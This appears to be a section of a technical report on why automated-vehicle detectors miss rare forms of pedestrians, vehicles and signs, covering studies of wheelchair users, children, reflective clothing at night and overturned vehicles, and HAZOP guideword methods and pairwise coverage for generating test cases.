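A detector may miss a child in a dinosaur costume who is fully visible at noon, 15 metres ahead. Any adult could tell from the camera image that this is a person, so the image contains enough information and the detector has not learned to use it. This makes the case rare in Jiang and colleagues' sense, and training on more pictures of costumed people can help.

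A pedestrian on a dark road 80 metres away might appear in the lidar data as three points, and a signpost could produce the same three points. If half of all such patterns come from people and half from posts, the best possible model would give each a probability of 50%, and a million more examples would not change that. A better sensor or a closer view could resolve a hard case like this, and driving more slowly would give the car time to get closer.

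The dataset by Mohr and colleagues contains both kinds. They filmed 34 able-bodied volunteers with wheelchairs, wheeled walking frames, crutches and canes at a junction on a university campus in Graz, Austria. Then they trained eleven networks to classify the aid in image patches that annotators had already marked.

| Aid | Training examples | Correct in the test, across eleven networks |
|---|---|---|
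| Wheelchair | 3,907 | 99% to nearly 100% |
| Walking frame | 3,178 | 95% to 98% |
| Crutch | 2,466 | 73% to 81% |
| Cane | 1,781 | 74% to 85% |

Wheelchair users are very rare in driving data. Mohr and colleagues counted only 35 in nuImages, a collection of camera images related to nuScenes. Yet eleven networks recognised wheelchairs almost perfectly once they had a few thousand examples. Crutches and canes were much harder because they are thin and look alike. The number of examples does not explain the difference well, since all eleven networks did better on canes than on crutches even though they had fewer examples of canes. The conditions were also easy, because the cameras never moved, some volunteers may have appeared in both the training and the test images, and the networks did not have to find anyone in the scene.

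Many real misses involve both an unfamiliar form and a difficult image. *WheelPose* (2024) took a model that had completely missed some wheelchair users and trained it further on computer-generated ones, after which it found the people it had missed. Some of them were in very dark or very bright scenes, where an observer might have blamed the lighting. The original model had already done well on wheelchair users who faced the camera, so its weakness did not extend to all wheelchair users.

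More data also does not guarantee a fix for a rare case. If 1 in 10,000 pedestrians carries a ladder, collecting 1,000 examples would mean labelling 10 million randomly chosen pedestrians. Koopman warns that retraining may fail even when the examples are available, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. The reason is still unsettled, but he suspects that *end-to-end* learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions, makes it harder to work out which examples would correct a faulty behaviour.

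### Reflective clothing at night

Tests of reflective clothing show how difficult it can be to tell a rare case from a hard one. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, tested the automatic emergency brakes of three 2023 cars (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark while an adult dummy crossed in front of it. The researchers varied the road lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers because people quickly recognise the pattern of moving joints as someone walking.

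The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. These are the figures for the Honda and the Mazda with low-beam headlights:

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
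|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for a dummy wearing the strips. With 20 lux of lighting, the level the US government recommends for crosswalks, the Mazda reduced its speed by 84% for a dummy in plain black clothes, but it didn't slow at all when the strips were added to the same clothes.

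One explanation is that the reflective strips spoil the image. They send headlight beams straight back towards the car, so they are extremely bright while the clothes around them stay dark. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate pieces instead of one human shape.

The other explanation is that the systems had rarely been exposed to such a figure during development. Test organisations use standard dummies, and those in the regular IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that these standards may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly for the dummy. The Honda CR-V's results are consistent with this concern. It had earned an "advanced" rating in the regular IIHS night test but did not slow in any run with the reflective jacket.

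The Subaru's near-perfect record shows that a production car could detect the dummy in these scenes. It does not show whether software caused the Honda's and Mazda's misses, because the Subaru had different sensors as well as different software. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar. The Honda and Mazda cameras may have recorded a poor image where the Subaru's did not.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, describes a similar test with newer cars and a different outfit. Engineers dressed the dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that road workers wear. They drove each car towards it at 40 km/h, five times by day and five times by night. At night, with low beams and no street lighting, the results differed from car to car.

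| Car | Avoided dummy in standard clothing | Avoided dummy in high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With five runs per condition, the changes for the Accord and the Malibu could be due to chance. Still, the Accord did not warn or brake in any of the five night runs with high-visibility clothing, though it had responded in three of five with standard clothing. In daylight it avoided the dummy in every run with either outfit.

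The daylight result favours the optical explanation, because the Accord still responded to the fluorescent outfit by day. It stopped responding only at night, when the bands reflected its headlights. But reflective clothing at night may also have been missing from the Accord's training data, even if the data included many road workers by day. Manufacturers could separate the two explanations by retraining the same system on night images of reflective clothing and repeating the test, but outsiders lack the software and training data to do this.

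Performance improved overall. When AAA ran its night test in 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy every time. In 2025, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs when it wore standard clothing. These are all driver-assistance systems, which generally have fewer and cheaper sensors than a robotaxi, so the results are weak evidence about Waymo's cars.

### Wheelchair users and children

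People with disabilities are rare in most driving datasets. nuScenes includes some wheelchairs, so *X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021) was slightly too strong in describing disabled people as entirely absent from large-scale vision datasets, but its point about combinations holds. If 1 in 5,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair and 1 in 50 crosses in the dark, about 1 in 250,000 is a wheelchair user crossing in the dark, assuming the two are independent. A dataset can thus contain hundreds of wheelchair users and still have none in the conditions where a crash is most likely.

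Some of these pedestrians remain difficult to detect and classify even after training. Liu and colleagues filmed graduate students with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes from a pole four metres high, labelled more than 28,000 images and trained seven detectors on them. The best reached a mean average precision of 49.5%, and the worst 27.8%. This score penalises missed objects, false alarms and loosely drawn boxes. When boxes only had to overlap the annotators' by half, the best score rose to 73.9%. The detectors also had to tell nine similar categories apart, such as a person resting with a walking frame and a person walking with one. A car does not need that distinction to brake, so 49.5% greatly understates how often a detector would detect a person.

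Detectors also have trouble with children, even though children are more common than wheelchair users. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that the miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

Children are rare in some training sets, with about one box for every hundred adult boxes in nuScenes. They are also smaller than adults, so they occupy fewer pixels at the same distance, which makes them harder to detect regardless of the training data. *Bias Behind the Wheel* therefore compared the box sizes of adults and children, and of detected and missed pedestrians. If size is the main reason detectors miss children, a higher-resolution camera will help more than adding pictures of distant children to the training set.

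### Overturned buses and the CODA images

For vehicles, the best-known experiment is *Strike (with) a Pose*, by Alcorn and colleagues (2019). They rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects, including a school bus and a fire engine, in many orientations and gave the images to Inception-v3, a widely used classifier. The classifier recognised the objects easily in their normal poses but got 97% of all possible poses wrong. Some errors had high confidence scores, such as 92% for labelling a photograph of an overturned school bus "snowplough". YOLOv3, a detector trained on different data, also failed on about three-quarters of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

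Those models are now old, and later ones have done better. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2022), Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks and found that accuracy fell by 29.5% on average when objects were in unusual poses. The best network, trained on about 300 million images, lost only 14.5%. Ollikka and colleagues (2024) then tested models trained on both images and text. Gemini 1.5 handled unusual poses very well, while Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 still had trouble. The benefit of larger training sets suggests that models miss an overturned bus mostly because they have seldom seen one. But all these tests used a single clearly visible object, without the distance, dirt and motion of a real road.

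CODA, a dataset of 1,500 unusual road scenes, comes closer to real driving. Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on three ordinary driving datasets, and the best found only 12.8% of the unusual objects. This figure mostly reflects novel classes. Traffic cones, bollards and barriers make up most of the objects in the largest part of the collection, and CODA also lists wheelchairs as a separate class.

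The results for known classes are more relevant. Li and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles as common classes, which together contain fewer than 600 objects. On these, the detectors' average recall ranged from 18.5% to 34.6%, compared with about 40% to 60% on test images from the datasets they had trained on. *Average recall* is a strict measure because it averages over increasingly exact requirements for the position of the box. When a box only had to overlap the annotators' box by half, the best detector found 63% of the unusual pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, all of which were in or near the car's path.

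Part of this gap may come from how Li and colleagues chose the objects. To search a million scenes from ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset, they first ran an existing detector and removed any common object it found. This left mainly objects that the detector had missed, which other detectors are likely to miss as well. But most detectors scored slightly higher on the common objects from ONCE than on those from CODA as a whole, so this selection probably does not explain much of the gap. The change of scenery is harder to rule out, because the images come from China, Germany and Singapore, and detectors trained elsewhere would probably do worse there even on ordinary cars.

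Li and colleagues also tried two *few-shot* methods, which are designed to learn a class from very few examples. They gave each method one labelled example of each of CODA's 34 classes, and neither performed well. One example of a form was far from enough for these detectors, which date from 2020 and 2021. Researchers have since tested much newer vision-language models on the same images.

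## How do guidewords generate unusual forms systematically?

Developers can collect training examples of a rare form only after someone has thought of it. Engineers who brainstorm will probably name well-known examples, such as costumes and overturned trucks, and may never think of a stop sign on the back of a lorry. Safety analysts have a more orderly method, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team of experts applies a fixed set of short prompts, called *guidewords*, to each part of a system.

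The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1970s to examine chemical plants, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), and the nuclear, oil, food and railway industries later adopted it. A team of experts might start with a valve, pick one of its parameters, such as flow, and add the guideword "more". They ask what "more flow" would mean at this valve, what could cause it, what harm it could do and how to prevent it, then move on to the next guideword. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) lists seven guidewords that every HAZOP uses. The examples in the last column are simple illustrations.

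| Guideword | Meaning | Liquid in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen | Nothing flows |
| More | There is too much of it | Too much flows |
| Less | There is too little of it | Too little flows |
| As well as | Something extra is present | Water gets into the oil |
| Part of | Something is missing | A mixture lacks one ingredient |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | The liquid flows backwards |
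| Other than | Something else takes its place | The pipe carries the wrong liquid |

Guidewords improve on brainstorming by making the team consider every combination, including those that look dull at first. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that too many or too few guidewords can spoil the result, which also depends heavily on the analysts' skill.

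Guidewords are also harder to apply to road users. "More flow" has a clear meaning because the plant's designers specified how much should flow, but nobody specified what a pedestrian should look like. Analysts therefore need some idea of what is normal before they can look for deviations. For a detector, the natural choice is the most common form in its training data, such as adults in nuScenes. The HAZOP standard also has no guidewords for the tasks of an automated vehicle, as *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* points out, so researchers have had to write their own.

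### A checklist for computer vision

Zendel and colleagues wanted to know which situations a test dataset for computer vision should contain. Nobody can test every possible image. Even for small greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 739,000 digits. With a list of known difficulties, testers could choose at least one image for each and leave out images that only repeat a difficulty already covered.

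The list comes from a model that treats vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and bounces off objects into a camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm to interpret. Information can get lost at each stage. The model has seven "locations": the light sources, the medium, the single object, the relations between several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.

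Each location has its own parameters, such as an object's position, size, orientation and texture, and there are 52 across all locations. To the seven basic guidewords, Zendel and colleagues added five about space, such as "where else", and five about time, such as "faster/slower". Applying the 17 guidewords to the 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. At least three of the authors worked through each location separately and then compared results, discarding a combination only if nobody could make sense of it. The work took a year and produced 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because some combinations had several meanings.

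Most of the entries concern light, lenses, sensors and software, but some under "object" come close to describing rare appearances. The first two columns below paraphrase the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. The road examples were added for this report because these entries are generic and do not mention pedestrians, vehicles or signs.

| Guideword and parameter | Meaning in the checklist | Possible road example |
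|---|---|---|
| More, orientation | The orientation is more unusual than expected | A truck on its side |
| Reverse, orientation | The orientation is the opposite of the usual one | A pickup towed backwards |
| Reverse, complexity | The shape is contrary to what was expected | A person in an inflatable costume |
| As well as, texture | The texture resembles the outline of another object | A student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt |
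| Other than, texture | The texture is completely different from the expected one | A car covered in artificial grass |
| Where else, position | The object is in a "forbidden" place | A stop sign on the back of a lorry |

The T-shirt is one of Koopman's examples, and the checklist predicts the error he feared, that the software will report the pictured object as a real one. Another entry describes an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, which causes glare and local overexposure. That is close to the optical explanation for why the cars failed to brake for a dummy with reflective strips. Someone using the checklist to plan a night test might have thought of dressing the dummy that way.

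Many entries depend on the word "expected". Programmers decide what is expected in a hand-designed algorithm, while for a learned detector it depends on the training data. A few entries mention training, including one in which a light source in a new position reduces the detection rate of an algorithm trained on older scenes. But the checklist has no parameter for training coverage, so it cannot separate rare forms from ordinary ones.

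### What the stereo-vision trial tested

Zendel and colleagues applied the checklist to *stereo vision*, which calculates the distance to each point in a scene from its shift between two images taken side by side. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries, judged 552 irrelevant to the task, and could not decide on 106 from the existing test data. They then searched three widely used stereo datasets for an example of each of the remaining 289.

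| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the best of the three therefore covered only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, concludes that existing stereo datasets concentrate on standard situations. The missing entries are useful because each one roughly describes a picture that the testers still need to take.

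The experts also outlined the areas of the images that contained hazards. Six stereo algorithms had error rates 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in these areas as over whole images, across all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave roughly the same error rates as whole images, so the small size of the outlined areas did not explain the difference. The results for KITTI were erratic because the laser measurements used as the correct answers covered only 37% of the outlined pixels.

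This is good evidence that the experts could identify areas that are difficult for stereo algorithms. It is weaker evidence that the guidewords helped, because no other group of experts searched the same images without the checklist. Stereo vision specialists might well have marked dark corners and blank walls anyway.

The trial also provides little evidence about rare appearances. All six algorithms matched small areas between two images, and none was a learned object detector. This matching doesn't require telling a person from a dinosaur, and a patterned costume might even be easier to match than a plain black coat. Most of the hazards found in the datasets involved overexposure, underexposure, a lack of texture or one object hiding another, which are mostly hard cases rather than rare ones in the terms of Jiang and colleagues.

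The emphasis on hard cases follows from the model, in which Zendel and colleagues define a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information. A clearly visible person in a costume causes no such loss. The entries on odd shapes and textures fit this definition poorly, and they are probably on the list because the guidewords led the experts to them.

In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018), from the same research group, later carried out a similar risk analysis for segmentation of driving scenes, in which software assigns a class to every pixel. The WildDash benchmark now sorts its hazards into ten groups. Nine cover blur, snow on the road, lens distortion, rain, reflections in the windscreen and similar difficulties. The tenth is "intra-class variations", meaning unusual representatives of a label. Rare appearances therefore have their own group, which they lack in the five-level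 scheme of Breitenstein and colleagues, but the group does not help anyone think of examples. In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Zendel (2022) also accepts that no specification of a real-world vision task can include every possible variation.

### Guidewords for learned perception

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) applies guidewords to what the perception software reports, rather than to the scene in front of the camera. "No" means that the software misses an object, "as well as" that it reports one that isn't there, and "other than" that it assigns the wrong class. The paper drops "before" and "after" from the standard list and adds "intermittent", for an object that the software finds, loses and finds again, or whose class keeps changing.

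A team using this method picks a function, such as emergency braking, and describes a driving scenario. The team then applies each guideword to the information the function needs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. For each deviation, it notes possible causes and consequences and writes a safety requirement if needed. Molloy and McDermid worked through examples for cruise control, lane centring, emergency braking and collision warnings.

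Molloy and McDermid use the Tempe crash to illustrate both "late" and "intermittent". "Intermittent" fits very well, because before the crash a team could have asked what would happen if an object's class kept changing, and might have discovered that Uber's software erased the track history each time. "Late" is a mistake, because according to the NTSB the system never identified the woman as a pedestrian, though Molloy and McDermid write that it did so 1.2 seconds before impact. The right guideword would have been "other than", since the system assigned her the wrong classes.

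This approach is useful for identifying which perception errors a car cannot tolerate. It is much less useful for finding rare forms, because a missed pedestrian is the same deviation whether the cause is a costume, a ladder or fog. The costume would come up only when the team discussed causes, with no guideword to prompt anyone to think of it.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to the development process, where the detector's gaps originate. Its method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the learned model, and the inside of the model. A team can therefore use guidewords to examine data collection and labelling, as it would valves in a plant. Five of the guidewords are new: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable"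 (for data that annotators cannot label).

Qi and colleagues tried HILLS on an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and a detector. One of their entries applies the guideword "incapable" to labelling. They list low accuracy as the consequence and incomplete data as the cause, and suggest checking the labels and setting a minimum reliability for critical objects. On the road, the same guideword could lead a team to the hand-held stop sign and its uncertain label.

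HILLS also gives the guideword "less" a new meaning, too little data. Applied to data collection, it would prompt a team to ask whether the training data lack certain forms of pedestrian, which is the right question for rare appearances. However, the team must still work out which forms those are. The data collection entry that Qi and colleagues print is instead about an attacker who contaminates the data. They also admit that the choice of guidewords is rather subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause.

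### Five steps to a catalogue of road hazards

To find the forms themselves, analysts have to apply guidewords to the things a car may meet. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, presents a method for this called GOBI, short for "guideword- and ontology-based" hazard identification. An *ontology* is a structured vocabulary of the things in the road environment, their attributes and their relations. GOBI has five steps:

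1. **Build the ontology.** It covers roads, signs, vehicles, pedestrians, animals, stray objects, weather, nearby buildings and social events such as festivals. Czarnecki started from WISE Drive, an ontology he had published in 2018.
2. **Identify hazards.** Analysts combine guidewords with the elements of the ontology and discard implausible results. "Exploding" and "manhole", for example, give "exploding manhole".
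3. **Analyse each hazard.** They describe its causes and effects, how likely it is and how a vehicle should respond. A manhole explosion can throw the heavy cover tens of metres into the air, but smoke from the vents sometimes gives several minutes' warning. New York's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches for such explosions between 2009 and 2018.
4. **Search for recordings.** They look for public videos and pictures of the hazard from dashcams, phones, doorbells, drones and roadside cameras, and check that these are genuine, for instance against news reports.
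5. **Annotate the recordings.** They note the place, time, weather and type of road, and list every hazardous condition with the seconds during which it is visible.

The last two steps feed back into the first two. If a video shows something missing from the ontology or the list of hazards, the analysts add it and may have to correct earlier annotations.

Czarnecki's guidewords differ from those of a traditional HAZOP. His list has nearly a hundred, most of them adjectives, and he expanded it as the work went on. Many describe behaviour or events, such as "speeding", "panicked" and "leaking". Those that relate to appearance include "damaged", "misplaced", "missing", "oversize", "overturning", "protruding", "raised" and "vandalized".

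The list also contains "unusual", "rare", "abnormal", "unfamiliar" and "out of context". These are weak prompts because they only repeat the question. An analyst given "unusual truck" still has to think of an unusual form, whereas "overturning truck" already describes one that a tester could look for or build. Traditional guidewords such as "reverse" are just as general, but they at least suggest a kind of change.

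By 2026, the catalogue contained 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. About a hundred of the conditions came from the first pass, in which Czarnecki applied guidewords to the ontology with help from the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rest came from searching for recordings and analysing them.

### What the recordings added

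On these figures, guidewords alone would have produced less than a third of the present catalogue. Yet even an ontology of only a hundred elements would give almost 10,000 combinations with a list of that length. Many would be nonsense, but many of the conditions that came from recordings would probably be among them. "Dislodged" is on the list of guidewords and manholes are in the ontology, so an analyst could in principle have arrived at a vehicle dislodging a manhole cover without a video. But the analyst would have to picture the scene from just a pair of words, which is difficult.

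An analyst working from a recording doesn't have to imagine the scene. One of Czarnecki's examples is a dashcam video from Burlington, Ontario, in which a tyre bursts on a motorway and the vehicle veers into oncoming traffic. He annotates eleven hazardous conditions in less than four seconds, including the burst tyre, a cloud of dust, loose vehicle parts and another driver's emergency manoeuvre. An analyst who started from "damaged vehicle" might have thought of only two or three of these.

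"Less than a third" may not hold as a general success rate for guidewords, because the number of conditions depends on how finely the analyst divides them. The catalogue has eleven conditions for manholes but only one for all costumed pedestrians. Some of the guidewords came from watching recordings, so the two sources are not fully separate. No second team tested what guidewords might have produced with more time, more experts or newer language models. CV-HAZOP, whose combinations were discussed for a year, has more entries than combinations.

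Recordings are also biased towards things that surprise people, because those are the videos people share. Czarnecki considers this an advantage, since ordinary driving datasets contain so few surprising events. It surely is one for known dangers such as crashes and floods, but it helps less with rare appearances, because a form can be missing from the training data without looking strange to anyone. Few people would upload a video because it shows a pedestrian in a winter parka or a yellow raincoat, though both can be rare in a particular detector's training data. Applying a guideword to the colour of clothing could lead to the raincoat, which a search for remarkable videos would probably miss.

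Czarnecki names several other limits. The catalogue will never be complete. A single camera shows only part of a scene. Most of the recordings involve human drivers, so hazards specific to automated cars may be missing. How often something appears in the collection is a poor measure of how often it happens, because videos of people riding on the outside of moving cars are easier to find than videos of an earthquake on a bridge. Rarity also depends on location. People riding on top of vans are fairly common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa but an edge case in North America.

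Czarnecki expects many of the hazards to be difficult for today's automated vehicles, but he did not run any driving system on the recordings. He leaves ranking the hazards by risk largely to expert judgement, and suggests a careful human driver's ability as a standard for what a car should handle.

### People, vehicles and signs in the catalogue

Most of the 347 conditions are events, manoeuvres or states of the road. By a rough count, about thirty describe a pedestrian, vehicle or sign in an unusual form. The following are the closest to rare appearances:

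| Class | Conditions in Czarnecki's catalogue |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | In a costume; on stilts; on a pogo stick; in an unusual pose; transporting an unusual object; emerging from a manhole; in an unusual group |
| Vehicle | Unusual-looking; overturned; oversize; carrying unusual cargo; covered in ice or snow; driving with the bonnet open; dump truck with a raised bucket; crane with a raised arm |
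| Traffic sign | Vandalised; damaged; faded; partly hidden; in the wrong place; temporary sign in the wrong place |

The entries vary a lot in their level of detail. "Pedestrian on stilts" is specific enough for a tester to stage or a developer to search for. "Unusual-looking vehicle" could mean anything from a parade float to a home-made camper van, and a team could tick it off after testing just one of them. Czarnecki acknowledges this tension between special categories and general ones with added attributes, and considers coverage more important than how exactly a catalogue divides up its hazards.

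The crashes described earlier provide a small test of the catalogue. The overturned truck in Taiwan has a clear entry. The woman in Tempe fits "pedestrian in unusual location on road", and possibly the entry on transporting an unusual object if a bicycle counts as one. The pickup in Phoenix was towed backwards at a constant angle, but the catalogue's three entries for towed vehicles cover only one that swings from side to side, one that breaks loose and one that rolls away. A tester could file the pickup only under the vague heading of unusual-looking vehicles. All of these crashes happened years before the catalogue appeared, so the two matches do not show that the method would have predicted them.

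The hand-held stop sign is missing too. The catalogue has entries for misplaced temporary signs and for unclear signals from a person directing traffic, but the worker with the sign falls between them. A catalogue with separate branches for people and signs can easily omit a case that belongs to both.

### A worked example

A small grid shows what guidewords can and cannot do for rare appearances. It applies four of the basic guidewords, plus "where else" from CV-HAZOP, to three known classes. The grid was made for this report and is not from any of these studies.

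| Guideword | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| As well as | Person carrying a bicycle | Car with a sofa tied to the roof | Stop sign covered in stickers |
| Part of | Worker in a manhole, visible from the waist up | Burnt-out car without doors or wheels | Stop sign with half the plate broken off |
| Reverse | *Nothing:* a person walking backwards looks ordinary in a single image | Overturned truck | Stop sign hanging upside down |
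| Other than | Person in a dinosaur costume | Van disguised as a giant shoe | Stop sign painted by hand on plywood |
| Where else | Person sitting on the roof of a van | *Nothing:* a car on the pavement still looks like a car | Stop sign on the back of a lorry |

Filling in the grid takes a few minutes and yields a form in thirteen of the fifteen cells. One cell is empty because a car on the pavement is in an unusual place but looks normal, and most analysts would probably agree to leave it blank. The cell for "reverse" and "pedestrian" is also empty, but another analyst might take "reverse" to mean upside down and write "person doing a handstand", a rare appearance that a street performer could easily provide. This is a good reason to have several people fill in the same grid separately, as the CV-HAZOP team did.

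Some filled cells are not clear cases of a rare appearance. The edge of the manhole hides the worker's legs, so a detector might miss the worker both because the image lacks information and because the form is rare. "Part of" will often produce such mixed cases. The plywood sign, like the hand-held one, may not belong to the class. A detector that labels the sign on the lorry "stop sign" is correct, but it would be dangerous for the car to then stop in the middle of a motorway. Training on more pictures of stop signs would not prevent this.

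The grid also omits the person in the yellow raincoat, although Koopman's team had found a problem with bright yellow clothing. The guideword "other than" could have led to this case, but the dinosaur costume, which was a guess, came to mind first and filled the cell.

Analysts can reduce this problem by applying the guidewords to separate attributes, such as outline, colour, posture and size, instead of the whole object. "Other than" applied to the colour of clothing leads almost directly to the raincoat. CV-HAZOP works this way and has an entry for objects in a different colour than expected. However, this approach makes the table larger. With six attributes for each class, the fifteen cells become ninety, not counting combinations of two unusual attributes in the same person.

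Attributes would still not lead an analyst to four people carrying an upside-down canoe over their heads, which from the side looks like a long hull with eight legs. The grid deals with one object at a time, so it can describe each person as a pedestrian with something extra, but the odd outline comes from the group. CV-HAZOP has a separate location for relations between objects, and Czarnecki's catalogue has an entry for unusual groups of pedestrians. Neither mentions a canoe, but either could prompt an analyst to look for such a case.

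A grid of any size produces only candidate forms. Before filming them, a team should count how many examples of each its own training data already contain.

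## How are the generated forms combined, grouped and ranked?

A team can first compare its candidate forms with lists that other engineers have published. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, gathered factors that had mattered in a variety of automated vehicle projects. They offered these as the start of a public master list, so that developers would not overlook problems that others in the industry already knew about. They called the list "almost certainly incomplete".

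The factors lie on four axes: the operational design domain, the objects and events around the car, the car's own manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. In general, a developer has to consider every combination across the four axes and show that the car handles it or exclude it from the car's intended use. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely. If a combination occurs once in 10 million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a thousand years, but a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would meet it about ten times a year.

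Only a few entries in the list concern rare appearances. It sorts people mostly by behaviour, such as cooperative, malicious or unaware of the automated system. The entries for parades, street festivals, farm equipment and blue stop signs come closer to describing rare appearances. In a blog excerpt from the list, Koopman and Fratrik added a "Mr. Rogers-saurus", a motionless figure from Pittsburgh's Dinosaur Parade. This is the reverse of the costume problem, because a car that mistook the figure for a pedestrian might wait for it to cross.

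UL, an American standards organisation, uses similar lists in UL 4600, its safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Each requirement comes with *prompt elements*, which range from mandatory to recommended, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL (2023) says these lists are not exhaustive and expects developers to add to them.

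A developer must consider every prompt and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not have to build a car that copes with all of them. A developer that excludes something from the operational design domain must also argue that the exclusion is safe. In one of UL's examples, a developer that excludes snow must still explain what the car will do if snow falls unexpectedly during a trip. By the same logic, an operator that suspended its service on Halloween would have to explain how its cars handle costumes during the rest of the year.

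Neither set of lists specifies how to combine the entries. Koopman and Fratrik call combining them an essential next step, because factors that a car handles well one at a time can still be dangerous together.

### From a list to attributes

Analysts combine forms systematically by breaking them down into attributes, such as pose and clothing, and giving each attribute a short list of values. An ontology can hold these attributes and the rules that connect them. *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* (Herrmann, Witt and colleagues, 2022) uses one to describe the environment in which a neural network has to work. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses another to look for conditions that make perception fail even when every component works as designed.

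According to Bogdoll and colleagues, the Herrmann team's ontology consists of 22 smaller ones and focuses on detecting pedestrians, including partly hidden ones, but it is not public. The Bogdoll team's ontology is public and has 100 classes, most taken from a standard language for describing driving scenarios. It can describe who moves where, what triggers each action and how the weather changes, but a pedestrian's appearance comes from a 3D model that the designer loads into the simulator. Designers can therefore easily add someone in a dinosaur costume without changing the ontology, but a team can't use the ontology as a checklist of clothing or outlines.

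An ontology also cannot show that a team has thought of everything. The industry body ASAM is developing a format for describing operational design domains, and its concept paper treats completeness as relative to a chosen reference. A description can place every attribute in the reference inside or outside the domain, but the reference itself can never be exhaustive. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such descriptions rest on human understanding of how things vary, which may differ from the variations that cause problems for a detector.

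### Covering every pair

Suppose a team describes pedestrians with six attributes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Pose | Walking, standing, sitting, crouching, lying |
| Clothing | Ordinary, bright yellow, reflective, costume |
| Carried object | None, bicycle, ladder, stop sign |
| Age | Adult, child, older person |
| Mobility aid | None, crutches, wheelchair |
| Visible part | Whole body, upper half, lower half |

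This gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 combinations. The team would exclude those that make no sense, such as walking while sitting in a wheelchair. Filming the rest would still be a huge job, and adding one more attribute with three values would triple the total.

*Pairwise coverage* needs far fewer test images. Every value of each attribute must occur at least once with every value of each other attribute. The six attributes form 15 pairs of attributes, which contain 200 pairs of values. One test image shows one value of each attribute, so it covers 15 of the 200. For example, an image of an adult in a costume, walking with a ladder, fully visible and without a mobility aid covers "costume and ladder", "walking and adult" and 13 other pairs.

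A simple way to build a covering set is to start with any sensible test and cross off the pairs it covers. The program then adds the test that covers the most remaining pairs, perhaps a child in a wheelchair who wears ordinary clothes, holds a stop sign and is visible only from the waist up. It repeats this step until no pairs are left. Later tests mostly repeat pairs that earlier ones covered.

The set needs at least 20 tests, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of pose and clothing, and each image can show only one pair. Covering every triple of values takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests. In either case, a program may need a few more tests than the minimum because it also has to fit in the other attributes.

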